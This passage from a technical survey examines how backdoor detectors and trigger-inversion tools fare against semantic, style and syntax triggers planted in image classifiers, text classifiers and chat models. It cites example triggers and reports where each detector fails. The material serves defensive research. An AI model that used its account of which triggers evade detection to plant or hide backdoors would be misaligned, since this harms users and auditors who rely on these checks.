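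The 95.6% measures only elicitation. Wang and colleagues also measured how closely the inverted triggers matched the planted ones by comparing the internal features that the two produced on another network, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. UNICORN's version of a planted trigger that reduced the number of colours in the picture worked on 96% of pictures but had a similarity of only 0.69, compared with 0.88 for a patch.

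None of these experiments recovered a concept. Both papers use the term "feature-space trigger", which sounds close to "semantic trigger", but it means a warp in the UNICORN paper and a warp, filter or generated pattern in the FeatureRE paper. UNICORN's eight attacks were a patch, a blended-in image, a wave pattern, three Instagram filters, a warp and the colour reduction. Each is a fixed operation that an attacker can apply to a picture regardless of what it shows.

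UNICORN and FeatureRE would probably both miss the green-car trigger. UNICORN, like Neural Cleanse, looks for a change that works on pictures from every class. FeatureRE goes through pairs of classes, so it could work with pictures of cars alone, and its transformation network is in principle flexible enough to learn to paint them green. Its limit on how much a picture can change might still prevent this, and FeatureRE's experiments did not include a trigger of this kind.

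### Patches as large as an object

Another way to relax the assumption is to let the patch grow until it can hold an object, but this can produce many false positives. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) used an inversion tool called ABS to scan 552 clean classifiers from a round of TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection. When ABS could use patches of up to 3,200 pixels, the maximum size of the planted patches in that round, it reported backdoors in more than 400 of the clean models.

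These false alarms come from natural triggers. A 25-by-25 patch showing the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made one clean classifier label 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos. A larger patch can hold more of the target class, and one that covers 80% of the picture can contain a junco.

EX-RAY takes the triggers that another tool has found and sorts the natural ones from the planted ones. Suppose a patch turns hummingbirds into juncos. EX-RAY first looks for the smallest set of internal features that separates the two classes, meaning that swapping these features between a hummingbird picture and a junco picture also swaps the labels. It then does the same for hummingbird pictures with and without the patch. A natural trigger works by supplying junco features, so the two sets should overlap. With $M_1$ as the mask for the first set and $M_2$ for the second, EX-RAY calls the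 trigger natural if

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i},\, M_{2,i}) > \beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\; \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

for some threshold $\beta$ between 0 and 1. It also counts a trigger as natural if each mask can do the other's job. The swap has to work in both directions because a patch can change the label by hiding hummingbird features as well as by adding junco features, and a one-way comparison can miss the first effect.

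Among the TrojAI models with patch triggers in that round, EX-RAY cut false alarms from 218 to 19. But it also discarded some real triggers, so the number of backdoors found fell from 254 of 276 to 198.

Liu and colleagues then tested triggers made of natural objects, using 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers and five with a composite (two-object) backdoor. To make room for such a trigger, they allowed patches of up to 600 pixels, more than half of the picture. ABS alone flagged all 25 models. With EX-RAY added, it flagged all five backdoored models but only four of the clean ones.

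The paper reports this as 84% accuracy, only slightly better than the 80% from calling every model clean. More usefully, the method missed no backdoors while raising false alarms on one in five clean models. That false alarm rate is still high for routine use, because an auditor who scanned 100 models, one of them backdoored, would get about 20 false alarms along with the real one. Results were similar for a trigger that imitated a reflection in a window. The method found all five backdoors and raised false alarms on three of 20 clean models.

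The composite experiment also produced a patch that partly revealed the concept. The condition was a car and an aeroplane together, and the target label was "bird". The recovered patch contained parts of a car, including wheels, and EX-RAY classed it as planted because wheels have little in common with birds. A person who saw the patch could reasonably guess that cars were involved, but that is only half of the condition. If the search had pasted the patch onto pictures of aeroplanes, the aeroplane would already have been present, and the patch would not reveal that it was required.

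In a clean model, ABS found a patch resembling deer antlers for the class "deer", the same natural trigger that Khaddaj and colleagues use in their argument. EX-RAY can separate the antlers from the wheels only by assuming that a planted trigger looks foreign to its target class. This assumption failed in one backdoored model. The two classes were road signs that differed in border color, red or white, and the planted trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY wrongly classified it as natural.

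### Looking for an unusual class

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, tested detectors on triggers that were already in the pictures. They trained 21 networks (14 backdoored and seven clean) on six datasets. They used two semantic triggers for each dataset and repeated the CIFAR-10 tests on a larger network.

The CIFAR-10 triggers were green cars, which the model labelled as frogs, and cars in front of a vertically striped wall, which it labelled as trucks. Other triggers included plaid shirts labelled as coats, left-turn signs on a dark background labelled as a speed limit, and kangaroos on grass labelled as faces. Each trigger affected only one class of picture, and on average the triggers worked 97% of the time.

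The team's detector, SODA, looks for a class that the network computes in an unusual way. It needs the model's internals and a small set of clean pictures, which do not have to include the trigger. SODA works on the last dense layer, close to the output. It takes one neuron $h$ at a time, adds 1 to its value and measures how much the score $y_c$ of each class $c$ changes:

$$I_c(h) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[y_c] - \mathbb{E}[y_c \mid do(h \to h+1)]\,\big|$$

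The averages are over clean pictures, and "do" means that the auditor forces the neuron to the new value, which is why the researchers call the analysis causal. Recording the neuron's activity without changing it could miss the backdoor, because a neuron that responds to green cars may be inactive on every clean picture. In a check with known triggers, the analysis picked out 90% of the neurons that stood out only on triggered pictures, but also 27% of those that stood out only on clean ones.

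Each class now has a profile showing how strongly each neuron affects it. SODA compares each class's profile with the average of the other classes' profiles and flags the class if the correlation is abnormally low. In the paper's example, the model labels the digit 8 on a blue background as a 3. The correlation was 0.45 for the digit 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other nine digits. The median-deviation rule from Neural Cleanse treats any index above 2 as an outlier, and the digit 3 has an index of about 4.4.

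SODA then looks for the class that the trigger affects. It runs clean pictures of the other classes through the model and checks which class produces an unusually high score for the target class. In the example, ordinary 8s produced an average score of 1.67 for the digit 3. Ordinary 5s produced 1.08, so the gap is narrower at this step. Some pairs of classes are similar even in a clean model, so if there are several candidates, SODA drops those whose pictures score high for the target class when the target's pictures also score high for them.

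SODA named the correct pair of classes for all 14 backdoored networks and flagged none of the clean ones. The inversion tools did much worse on the same networks:

- Neural Cleanse called 13 of the 14 backdoored networks clean and named the wrong target for the other. It also flagged three clean networks.
- K-Arm called seven backdoored networks clean and named the wrong classes for the other seven. It also flagged three clean networks.
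- EX-RAY gave nine backdoored networks a probability above 60% of having a backdoor, and gave the other five and all seven clean ones less than 50%.

EX-RAY gave the network with the green-car trigger a 98% probability of having a backdoor, a better result than its assumption would suggest. Green is an ordinary feature of frogs, so EX-RAY might have classified the trigger as natural.

SODA's score comes from a small sample, with only seven clean networks. Even if its actual false alarm rate were 35%, SODA would raise no false alarms on seven clean networks about one time in 20.

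SODA detects the backdoor and repairs the model, but it does not recover the trigger. For the digit example, it outputs "8 to 3", with no mention of blue. To repair the model, it alters the pixels of clean pictures of 8s until the model classifies them as 3s. It then retrains the weights connected to the suspicious neurons so that the model labels these pictures as 8s again. Afterwards the triggers no longer worked on any of the 14 networks, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points on average.

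The altered pictures should contain some features of the trigger, and an auditor could check them for blue backgrounds. Sun and colleagues used them only for the repair. The repair's success is indirect evidence that the pictures resembled the real trigger, but much of that success may be due to the choice of which weights to retrain.

Knowing the pair of classes would still help an auditor find the trigger by other means. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of cars, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues counted 30 green ones among its pictures. If green cars are equally rare in new photographs, a sample of 500 cars has a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor could pick out the cars the model labels as frogs and look for what they have in common. Ordinary mistakes would be mixed in, so one green car would not be enough to identify the trigger.

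### Comparing a model with clean ones

Berta and colleagues designed their method for a consumer protection authority to test a company that trains models for customers. The authority poses as a customer ("mystery shopping"), supplies a dataset and training instructions, and checks the returned model for a backdoor. Unlike most auditors, it can train clean versions of the same model, because it supplied the data and instructions.

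The authority trains a pool of reference models, 14 clean and 14 backdoored in most experiments. To make a backdoored CIFAR-10 model, the researchers added pictures from an unrelated category to one class, such as pictures of fruit and vegetables to the class "horse". The company's backdoor can use a category the authority has never considered.

For each test picture, the method compares the raw class scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ that two models produce before converting them to probabilities:

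$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{\langle z_1, z_2\rangle}{\lVert z_1\rVert\,\lVert z_2\rVert}$$

The value $d(x)$ is 0 when the two models' scores for picture $x$ point in the same direction. The distance between the models is the standard deviation of $d(x)$ over all the test pictures, so it is large when the models disagree much more on some pictures than on others. The suspect's final score is its median distance from the clean models. The authority sets the threshold that best separates the clean and backdoored models in its pool, and flags the suspect if its score is above that threshold.

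The researchers tested the method by classifying each model with the help of all the others. With ordinary test pictures and ordinary training, they classified 26 of 28 models correctly on CIFAR-10 and the same number on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. They got all 28 right on both datasets when the models had undergone adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to make them hard to classify. So the method can detect a fruit backdoor without showing the model a picture of fruit. It did less well on a face-recognition task, where the best version got 24 of 28 right.

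SODA did badly on these models. On the CIFAR-10 models with ordinary training, it got 15 of 28 right, where guessing would get 14. It got 23 of 28 right on the models with the strongest adversarial training. K-Arm got at most 19 right on CIFAR-10, and EX-RAY got at most 17 right on Imagenette.

SODA's perfect score in the earlier tests therefore does not extend to all semantic backdoors. Both sets of experiments included ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so the architecture and dataset alone cannot explain the difference. The kind of trigger is a more likely reason. SODA uses the link between two classes, and a green car is still a car, whereas fruit belongs to none of the ten classes. But the models were also trained differently, and neither paper separates the effect of training from that of the trigger.

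One version of the method comes closer to recovering the trigger by generating test pictures from the suspect model. It first looks for internal features that strongly activate a class but point away from that class's normal examples. A second network then produces a picture with those features. For a model that labelled fruit and vegetables as horses, the pictures generated for "horse" looked like fruit.

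That is a useful clue, but Berta and colleagues did not test whether people could name the category from such pictures. "Fruit" may also describe what the model learned too narrowly. Many of the models tended to assign unfamiliar pictures to the poisoned class, including some from categories that nobody had added to it. An auditor who correctly guessed the planted category could therefore still fail to predict many of the pictures that set off the behaviour.

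The generated pictures also worked most reliably against a company that knew the method and trained its backdoored model to imitate a clean one. In a test that mixed such models with ordinary ones, the best version classified 43 of 50 correctly.

The main limitation is that the authority must know both the training data and the training recipe, so it can't test a model trained on private data or a downloaded model with undocumented training. Building the pool takes about 100 times as much compute as training one model, although the authority can reuse it as long as the test task stays secret. A model without a backdoor could also be far enough from the clean models to fail the test, for example if a company trained it for too short a time to save money.

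### Putting the trigger into words

The experiments so far leave open whether a person could name a concept from the pictures that a tool produces. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this by planting 12 triggers in a classifier with 1,000 classes and measuring how well pictures from various tools helped people identify them. Four triggers were patches, four were visual styles (such as jaguar fur or wood grain) and four were objects that occur naturally in photographs (a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut). For example, the model tended to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas.

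The best of the seven existing tools adjusts the inputs of an image generator rather than individual pixels, which keeps its patches closer to recognisable things. The researchers concluded that such tools still had much room for improvement. They point out that generated pictures are often hard to describe, and that a picture that looks like a fork may affect the model through some other detail. One of their own tools avoids the difficulty of describing generated pictures by searching real photographs for objects to paste into the picture.

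They also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the model's answer. Even when the picture contained the trigger, most of these tools struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did. An auditor who has found one triggered picture may therefore still not know which part of it is the trigger.

The object triggers were also much weaker than the others, working on 31% to 43% of the pictures containing them, compared with 92% to 98% for the patches. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), a contest based on the same benchmark, used four secret object triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), which worked 18% to 40% of the time. FeatureRE flags a model only if its candidate trigger works more than 80% of the time, and UNICORN requires 90%. These tools might still detect such a backdoor, because an optimised pattern can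 be stronger than the planted trigger, but searching for something that works on nearly every picture is a poor way to find a concept that works on about a third of them.

The table compares the methods by what they assume about the trigger and how far they got towards recovering it.

| Method | Assumption about the trigger | What it returns | Degree of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE | A transformation that gives a small group of internal features nearly constant values | A transformation and a region of feature space | Detection of patches, filters, warps and generated patterns, with 93% average accuracy; no test on a concept |
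| UNICORN | A fixed pattern in some transformed version of the picture | A transformation, a mask and a pattern | Elicitation on 95.6% of pictures, for fixed operations only |
| EX-RAY with ABS | A patch, possibly large, whose features look foreign to the target class | A patch, classed as natural or planted | Detection of all five composite backdoors, with four false alarms among 20 clean models; one patch showed half of the condition |
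| SODA | A rare feature of one class that leads to one other class | The two classes and a repaired model | Detection of all 14 backdoors in its own tests, but close to chance on some later models; no trigger recovery |
| Reference pool of Berta and colleagues | Any unfamiliar category added to a class, with known training data and recipe | A verdict and, in one version, generated pictures | Detection, with 26 to 28 of 28 models correct in the main tests; fruit-like pictures in one example |
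| Picture-generating tools tested by Casper and colleagues | A patch, style or object that a person could recognise | Pictures for a person to interpret | Some help in naming triggers, but not reliable |

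## Controlled experiments on text classifiers

A text classifier sorts reviews, comments or news stories into a few classes, so an auditor can try each class as the possible target, as with images. Searching for the trigger is harder than with images because an optimiser can change a pixel's colour slightly and check whether that helps, but it can't change a word by a small amount. PICCOLO and DBS, two tools from the Purdue University group that also worked on EX-RAY, can still find most fixed triggers. They have mixed results on triggers that depend on how a text is written, and some of their successes come from finding words that tend to accompany the trigger rather than the trigger itself.

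### Making word choice adjustable

A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The simplest way to search for a trigger is to adjust this vector directly, but the result rarely matches a real word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues) describes a classifier whose trigger was the word "immensity". An optimised vector changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but the word with the nearest vector, "lankan", changed the label of only a quarter of them.

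Both tools search over weighted mixtures of real words instead. DBS comes from Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*. For each position in the trigger, it gives every token $j$ in the vocabulary a score $w_j$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\lambda)}$$

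DBS then feeds the model the weighted average of all the token vectors. Small changes in the scores now cause small changes in the model's output, so the optimiser can find which tokens to favour.

A blend of 30,000 tokens is not a word, and the model may react to it in ways that no real text would cause. Lowering the temperature $\lambda$ concentrates the blend on one token. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 51%, 31% and 19% at a temperature of 2, but the first token has 98% of the weight at 0.25.

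A search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on a token that has little effect, so DBS starts at a high temperature and lowers it in steps. At regular intervals it checks the loss, which is small when the blend pushes the sample texts into the target class. If the loss is below a bound, DBS halves the temperature. Otherwise it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores before trying again. Most optimisers have no way to detect that they are stuck, but DBS can treat a large loss as a sign of it, because a planted trigger should produce a very small one. DBS flags the model if the final string has a loss below a detection threshold.

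PICCOLO searches over about 7,000 whole words. In the "immensity" model, the trigger is made up of the tokens "im", "men" and "sity". An older token-by-token search returned "im", "van" and "duty", which worked on only 70% of the sentences. PICCOLO keeps the tokens of a word together, so raising the weight of "immensity" raises all three at once. It searches for two words, tests the most likely candidates alone and in pairs, and flags the model if any of them works on more than 90% of the sentences.

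A few words from a long trigger may not reach 90%, so PICCOLO has a second test. For each candidate word, it trains a simple classifier to detect the word from the model's internal summary of a sentence. It also measures how much each number in that summary affects the target label. If the numbers that indicate the word's presence are also the ones that determine the label, the model is unusually sensitive to that word. PICCOLO measures this overlap with a dot product and flags the model if the result exceeds 170. For one model with a seven-word trigger, the trigger word "belief" scored 193, while the highest score in a clean comparison model was 119.

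Both tools did well on fixed triggers. In a test set of 480 models from the TrojAI competition, PICCOLO flagged 213 of the 240 backdoored models and 18 of the 240 clean ones. Without the second test, its accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. DBS reached 95% accuracy on models from the same competition round.

### Triggers that change how a text is written

Researchers have tested the tools on four kinds of trigger that have no fixed wording. The table shows each kind applied to the same made-up sentence, "The plot falls apart in the last half hour."

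| Trigger | Sentence with the trigger | What triggered texts have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Style | "And in the last half hour the plot was rent asunder, and great was its fall." | They sound like the Bible, or like some other chosen source |
| Syntax | "When the last half hour comes, the plot falls apart." | They follow a sentence pattern, such as an opening subordinate clause |
| Perplexity | "The plot falls apart in the last half hour. It is one of the worst films of the year." | They contain a passage written by the attacker's language model |
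| Synonym | "The story falls apart in the final half hour." | They contain the word substitutions that the attacker's program prefers |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. In this kind of attack, the attacker's model writes a different continuation for each text, so no particular words recur. However, machine-written passages tend to be more predictable than human writing. Synonym triggers also vary from text to text. In one example from Liu and colleagues' paper, "almost gags on its own gore" becomes "practically gags around its own gore".

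All four triggers concern how a text is written, not its topic or the people it mentions, so results on these triggers don't show whether the tools could find a backdoor that reacts to any mention of a politician.

### What the tools found in sentence structure

Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on syntax triggers with three datasets and two kinds of network. It detected 115 of 120 backdoored models and wrongly flagged seven of 120 clean ones. On synonym triggers, it detected 113 of 120 backdoored models, with 13 false alarms. Shen and colleagues tested DBS on the same two attacks, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each, and reported 95% accuracy on syntax triggers and 100% on synonym triggers.

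These scores are surprisingly high for tools that look for words. To find out why, Liu and colleagues counted phrases in the training data. The program that had rewritten the poisoned sentences kept reusing a few openings. "When you" appeared three times in the clean film-review data and 120 times in the poisoned data, and "when they" went from zero to 44. A model trained on such data can learn to react to these phrases as well as to the sentence structure, and PICCOLO finds the phrases.

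The same thing happened with synonyms. From eight backdoored models, PICCOLO recovered 17 words that were enough to change the label on every sentence in a test sample. The substitution program used these words much more often than ordinary writers did.

So PICCOLO found working substitutes for the trigger, which is enough to flag a model. But a description such as "contains 'when you'" would miss a sentence that opens with "As the credits rolled" and wrongly include "I cried when you left", which contains the phrase but doesn't open with a subordinate clause. PICCOLO's success also depends on how the attacker rewrote the training data. A rewriting program that varied its openings more would leave fewer phrases to find, even though the trigger would be the same sentence pattern.

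Another weakness of the DBS figures is that the loss threshold varied by attack. Shen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 to calculate accuracy for the syntax and synonym attacks, but a threshold of 1 for a third attack, which required several fixed words to appear together. With the threshold of 1, DBS classified 35 of 40 models correctly. The researchers knew which models had backdoors, so they could see which threshold best separated those models from clean ones. An auditor with a single unknown model has to choose the threshold without knowing which kind of trigger to expect.

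### The comparison on style triggers

Neither team tested its tool on style triggers. The developers of CLIBE, a detector presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, tested both tools on them as part of a larger comparison. They used four datasets and two families of language model, BERT and RoBERTa. For each combination of trigger, dataset and model family, they compared 40 backdoored classifiers with 40 clean ones. They also tuned the rival tools' thresholds to favour those tools, so a badly chosen threshold is unlikely to explain a poor result.

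On BERT models with style triggers, the detection rates across the four datasets were:

| Tool | Lowest detection rate | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 7.5% (3 of 40) | 45% (18 of 40) |
| DBS | 0% (0 of 40) | 42.5% (17 of 40) |
| CLIBE | 95% (38 of 40) | 100% (40 of 40) |

Even on their best datasets, PICCOLO and DBS missed more than half of the backdoors, as one would expect if the tools depend on repeated phrases, which style triggers lack.

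The RoBERTa models were an exception. DBS caught all 40 style backdoors in classifiers trained on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, but almost none in those trained on the other three datasets. If DBS could recognise style in general, its results should not depend so heavily on the dataset.

Text length may be one reason, since a few inserted words change the style of a short film-review sentence more than that of a long text. But length can't be the full explanation, because DBS never caught more than 42.5% of the style backdoors in BERT models, some of which were trained on SST-2.

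RoBERTa also divides text into tokens differently, for example by keeping capital letters, which the common lower-case version of BERT discards. If the rewriting program left odd capitals or punctuation in short sentences, RoBERTa could have learned to react to them, and DBS could have found them as ordinary tokens. The clean models may matter too, because DBS compares losses and would do well if the clean SST-2 models happened to be unusually hard to fool with a short string.

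Detection rates don't show which of these explanations is correct. An auditor would have to check whether the same tokens recur in the 40 strings that DBS returned, then count those tokens in the poisoned training data, as Liu and colleagues did for syntax. If most of the strings contained "unto" or a stray comma, DBS had found a by-product of the rewriting. Until someone does this check, the perfect score on one dataset is weak evidence that a word search can find a style.

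### Changing the weights instead of the words

CLIBE looks for a small change to the model's weights that sends every text to one class, so it doesn't have to write a trigger. The method is similar to Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small change to the input that sends every picture to one class.

It starts by choosing a possible target label $y_t$ and a few reference texts that the model puts in other classes. It then searches for a small change $\delta$ to the weights $\theta$, in the layers that let the model combine information from different words. In outline, the search solves

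$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{x \in R} \ell\big(y_t,\, f_{\theta+\delta}(x)\big) \quad \text{with } \delta \text{ kept small}$$

where $R$ is the set of reference texts and $f_{\theta+\delta}$ is the altered model.

Success at this stage is little evidence of a backdoor, because a model with millions of weights can usually learn to mislabel a handful of texts. CLIBE therefore tests the altered model on texts that it didn't use in the search. A backdoored model has an internal mechanism that leads from the trigger to the target label. If a small change to the weights activates that mechanism, the change should also affect new texts, whatever they contain. A clean model has no such mechanism, so the change is more likely to rely on peculiarities of the reference texts and to work unevenly on others.

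To measure this, CLIBE looks at how strongly the altered model prefers the target label on each new text, using the difference between class scores. It then calculates the entropy of these differences, which is low when they are all similar and high when they are spread out. If we sort the differences into bins and write $p_b$ for the share of texts in bin $b$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log_2 p_b$$

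Suppose an auditor tests two altered models on 100 new texts each and sorts the results into eight bins. For the first model, 90 texts fall into one bin near the top of the range and ten into the next, so the entropy is about 0.47. For the second, the texts are spread evenly over all eight bins, so the entropy is 3. CLIBE flags a model when the entropy is below a threshold, so with a threshold of 1 it would flag only the first model.

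No step in this procedure requires triggered texts to share a word, so CLIBE can use the same test for triggers based on style, syntax or perplexity. For the same reason, it can't identify the trigger. It produces an altered set of weights and a suspicious label, and an auditor can't tell from either that the trigger is, for example, biblical style.

An auditor who knows the suspicious label could rewrite 50 ordinary texts in each of 20 styles, run them through the original model (only 1,000 runs), and check which style makes the model assign that label. This would identify the trigger only if the 20 styles included the right one or one close to it.

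CLIBE had weaker results on source-specific syntax triggers, which work only on texts from one class. For example, an attacker might train a model to label sports stories as business when they open with a certain kind of clause, but to label political stories as usual. Because the trigger depends on both the sentence pattern and the original class, a small change to the weights that imitates the pattern may fail on many texts, which makes a backdoored model look more like a clean one. Rules such as "fruit and snow sports" pose a similar problem because a text must meet both conditions.

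The high detection rates also come from clean and backdoored models that the developers trained under matching conditions for the experiment. Public models vary much more in their training, which makes a single entropy threshold harder to justify.

### Searching for readable text

Other researchers have tried to make the search return text that a person could recognise as the trigger. An early tool, T-Miner, trains a separate network to alter random word sequences until the suspect model changes its answer. When Liu and colleagues ran it on the "immensity" model, it inserted words such as "minority", "concord" and "robbers", none of which worked on more than 30% of sentences. They argued that such a network would need to learn in advance what triggers tend to look like, which is hard when a trigger could be anything from a single letter to a paraphrasing pattern.

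Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, used a language model to steer the search towards fluent text. Their tool, SemInv, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\ell_{\text{flip}} + \lambda\Big(\big|s(x) - s(x \oplus t)\big| + s(t)\Big)$$

Here $s$ measures how unlikely a text is under the language model, $x$ is a clean text, $t$ is the candidate trigger and $x \oplus t$ is the text with the trigger inserted. The first term, $\ell_{\text{flip}}$, is small when the trigger moves texts to the target label. The penalty is small when the trigger reads naturally and doesn't make the text around it much stranger. Xie and colleagues set the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, to 0.1.

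A fluency penalty can help distinguish a planted word from another string that works better. In one TrojAI model, the planted trigger was "tale", but "marven" pushed the model more strongly towards the target label, so a search based only on the label would choose "marven". The fluency penalty shifted the search to "tale", because an ordinary English word disrupts a sentence less than "marven" does.

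SemInv also changes the method for deciding whether a model has a backdoor. It moves the candidate trigger to the start, middle or end of the text, tries it on different classes, and removes 20%, 40% or 60% of it. A planted trigger often works only under certain conditions, so these changes may sharply alter its success rate, while a string that fools a clean model behaves differently. Xie and colleagues chose these three tests using 25 clean and 25 backdoored models. On the TrojAI test set for sentiment, SemInv reached 94% accuracy, at most a few percentage points higher than PICCOLO and DBS.

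The team also tried five other attacks, including one with a syntax trigger and one with synonyms, again with 25 clean and 25 backdoored models. SemInv did better than the older tools on most of the five, but it always returns a string of five tokens to insert into a text. Such a string could contain a common opening or a frequent synonym, which would make it a better clue than "marven", but it can't express the rule "any sentence that opens with a subordinate clause". Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that the tool often fails to reconstruct even the exact words of a fixed trigger, partly because its fixed-length output can't match longer or shorter triggers.

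None of the attacks in the experiments used a style, although the paper mentions biblical style as an example of a semantic trigger. The fluency penalty might even make styles harder to find. It favours ordinary modern English such as "when you see", and a language model would probably assign a lower probability to "and it came to pass" inserted into a complaint about a phone charger. "Semantic" in the paper's title mainly means that the recovered text should read naturally.

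### Letting a language model propose the trigger

A language model can rewrite a whole text, so it could in principle reproduce a style or sentence pattern that no inserted string can. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool based on this idea. The tool starts with the poisoned training data, a large advantage over tools that have only the finished model and a few clean texts.

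First, the tool trains a classifier on the poisoned data and tracks how the classifier's confidence in each example changes. Models tend to learn backdoors quickly, so poisoned examples show large changes early in training. The tool takes the 5% of examples with the largest changes and treats their most common label as the target. Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then reads texts with that label and proposes a pattern they might share.

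The language model next rewrites texts from the other classes to fit this pattern. The backdoored classifier labels the rewritten texts, and its scores go back to the language model, which revises the pattern and tries again. Only the language model's instructions change, while its weights stay the same. Finally, the tool retrains the classifier on the rewritten texts with their correct labels, so that the pattern no longer leads to the target label.

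In the paper's example of this process, the tool recovered the fixed trigger "cf". After reading the poisoned texts, the language model suggested that an abbreviation like "cf" might be the common feature. It then added "cf" to a film review, and the classifier's scores for the two labels changed from 2.5 and −2.9 to −2.7 and 3.0.

For style and syntax triggers, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the original one still worked after the repair. They compared their tool with several other defences, including MuScleLoRA, which repairs a model without looking for the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate on three datasets: film reviews (SST-2), hate speech (HSOL) and news stories (AG News).

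| Dataset and trigger | Before repair | After BadLLM-TG | After MuScleLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, biblical style | 70% | 25% | 37% |
| SST-2, syntax | 95% | 14% | 31% |
| HSOL, biblical style | 85% | 11% | 18% |
| HSOL, syntax | 98% | 29% | 1% |
| AG News, biblical style | 99.8% | 20% | 3% |
| AG News, syntax | 94% | 14% | 97% |

BadLLM-TG weakened every backdoor, so its rewritten texts probably had something in common with the real triggers. But MuScleLoRA did better in two of the six cases without searching for a trigger, so a successful repair doesn't prove that a method found the trigger. The paper does not include the language model's final pattern for either biblical style or syntax. For biblical style, it could have been "write like the King James Bible", or something narrower, such as beginning each sentence with "and".

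The language model can also change the label without using the backdoor. The tool rewards any rewrite that makes the classifier choose the target label, and its scoring has no separate term for preserving meaning. If the target label is "positive", the language model could succeed by making a negative review more favourable. Retraining the classifier to label that text negative would damage its ordinary performance.

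This might help explain why the repair reduced accuracy on clean texts from 91% to 70% for syntax on SST-2. In the other five cases in the table, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points. A rewriting pattern that was too broad or that produced awkward sentences could also have caused the larger drop.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the tool to see which ones mattered. Without repeated revisions of the pattern, the HSOL syntax trigger still worked 97% of the time after the repair, almost as often as before it. Without the classifier's scores as feedback, it worked nearly every time. The biblical style trigger worked 62% of the time without the revisions and 56% without the scores. The language model's first analysis of the poisoned data was therefore more useful for style than for syntax, perhaps because a shared biblical style is easier to notice than a shared arrangement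 of clauses.

The trigger was unusually easy to notice in the poisoned data because 20% of all training examples were poisoned. If a dataset has two equal classes and the attacker moves altered texts from one to the other, the target class ends up with 70% of the data, and nearly three in ten of its texts contain the trigger. Someone who downloads only the finished classifier can't read these examples, so they would have to guess the first pattern.

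Even so, a written instruction for rewriting texts is more promising than a five-token string, because it can describe a style. An auditor could test the description by giving it to people who haven't seen the training data and asking them to predict which new texts will activate the backdoor. The test should include near misses, such as old-fashioned English that isn't biblical, or modern writing about the Bible.

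## Searching the prompts, leaked training data and outputs of language models

Unlike a text classifier, a chat model has no short list of labels for an auditor to try one by one. Its hidden behaviour could be to output any sentence, or to slant its answers in a way that no particular sentence expresses. Researchers have therefore tried starting the search from other places, including the model's output, the poisoned examples it has memorised, and long lists of candidate triggers.

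### Why free-form output makes inversion harder

Shen, Cheng and colleagues explain in *BAIT* that an auditor applying classifier methods to a chat model would need a separate trigger search for each possible target sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{31}$ possible target sentences of seven tokens.

Even if the auditor knew the sentence, the search would be hard. As with a text classifier, an optimiser can't adjust the trigger gradually. The trigger has to work on many different prompts, whereas most automated jailbreak searches only need a string that works on one. It also has to produce every token of the sentence in order, and one wrong token early in the answer can change the rest.

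The team also tried searching for the trigger and the target together. This search adjusts a candidate trigger until the model begins its answers to different prompts with the same token, then fixes that token as the start of the target and moves on to the next one. Every new token adds another goal for the trigger to meet, and the search did not converge. On a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four optimisers all ended with a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the planted trigger and target.

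On a larger set of models, five inversion tools adapted in this way averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

A concept trigger with a slanted answer is harder still, because even the answers to different prompts need not share any wording.

Inversion of fixed phrases now works well when the output is one word from a known list. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models used as classifiers. A simple search on such models tends to return natural triggers, such as "Effective" for the label "positive". Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) penalises any candidate that moves the model's activations towards those of ordinary examples of the target class. In one model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the penalty raised "seriously"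 from 830th place to second among about 30,000 tokens. The team also planted this phrase in models that sort questions into seven topics. CSO recovered 25 of 30 trigger words (three in each of ten models) when the poisoned examples kept their correct labels, and all 30 when the labels were wrong. Without the penalty, the same search recovered 5 and 8 respectively.

The penalty could cause CSO to miss a trigger concept related to the target label. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent" and the target label was "positive", CSO detected none of the ten backdoored models. Li and colleagues then tried 20 other words of praise as triggers. These had a median success rate of 42% and a maximum of 73%, compared with 13% and 34% on models with the "Tell me seriously" trigger. The backdoor had partly spread from two words to praise in general, which is the kind of signal that CSO is designed to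 ignore.

### Recovering the output instead of the trigger

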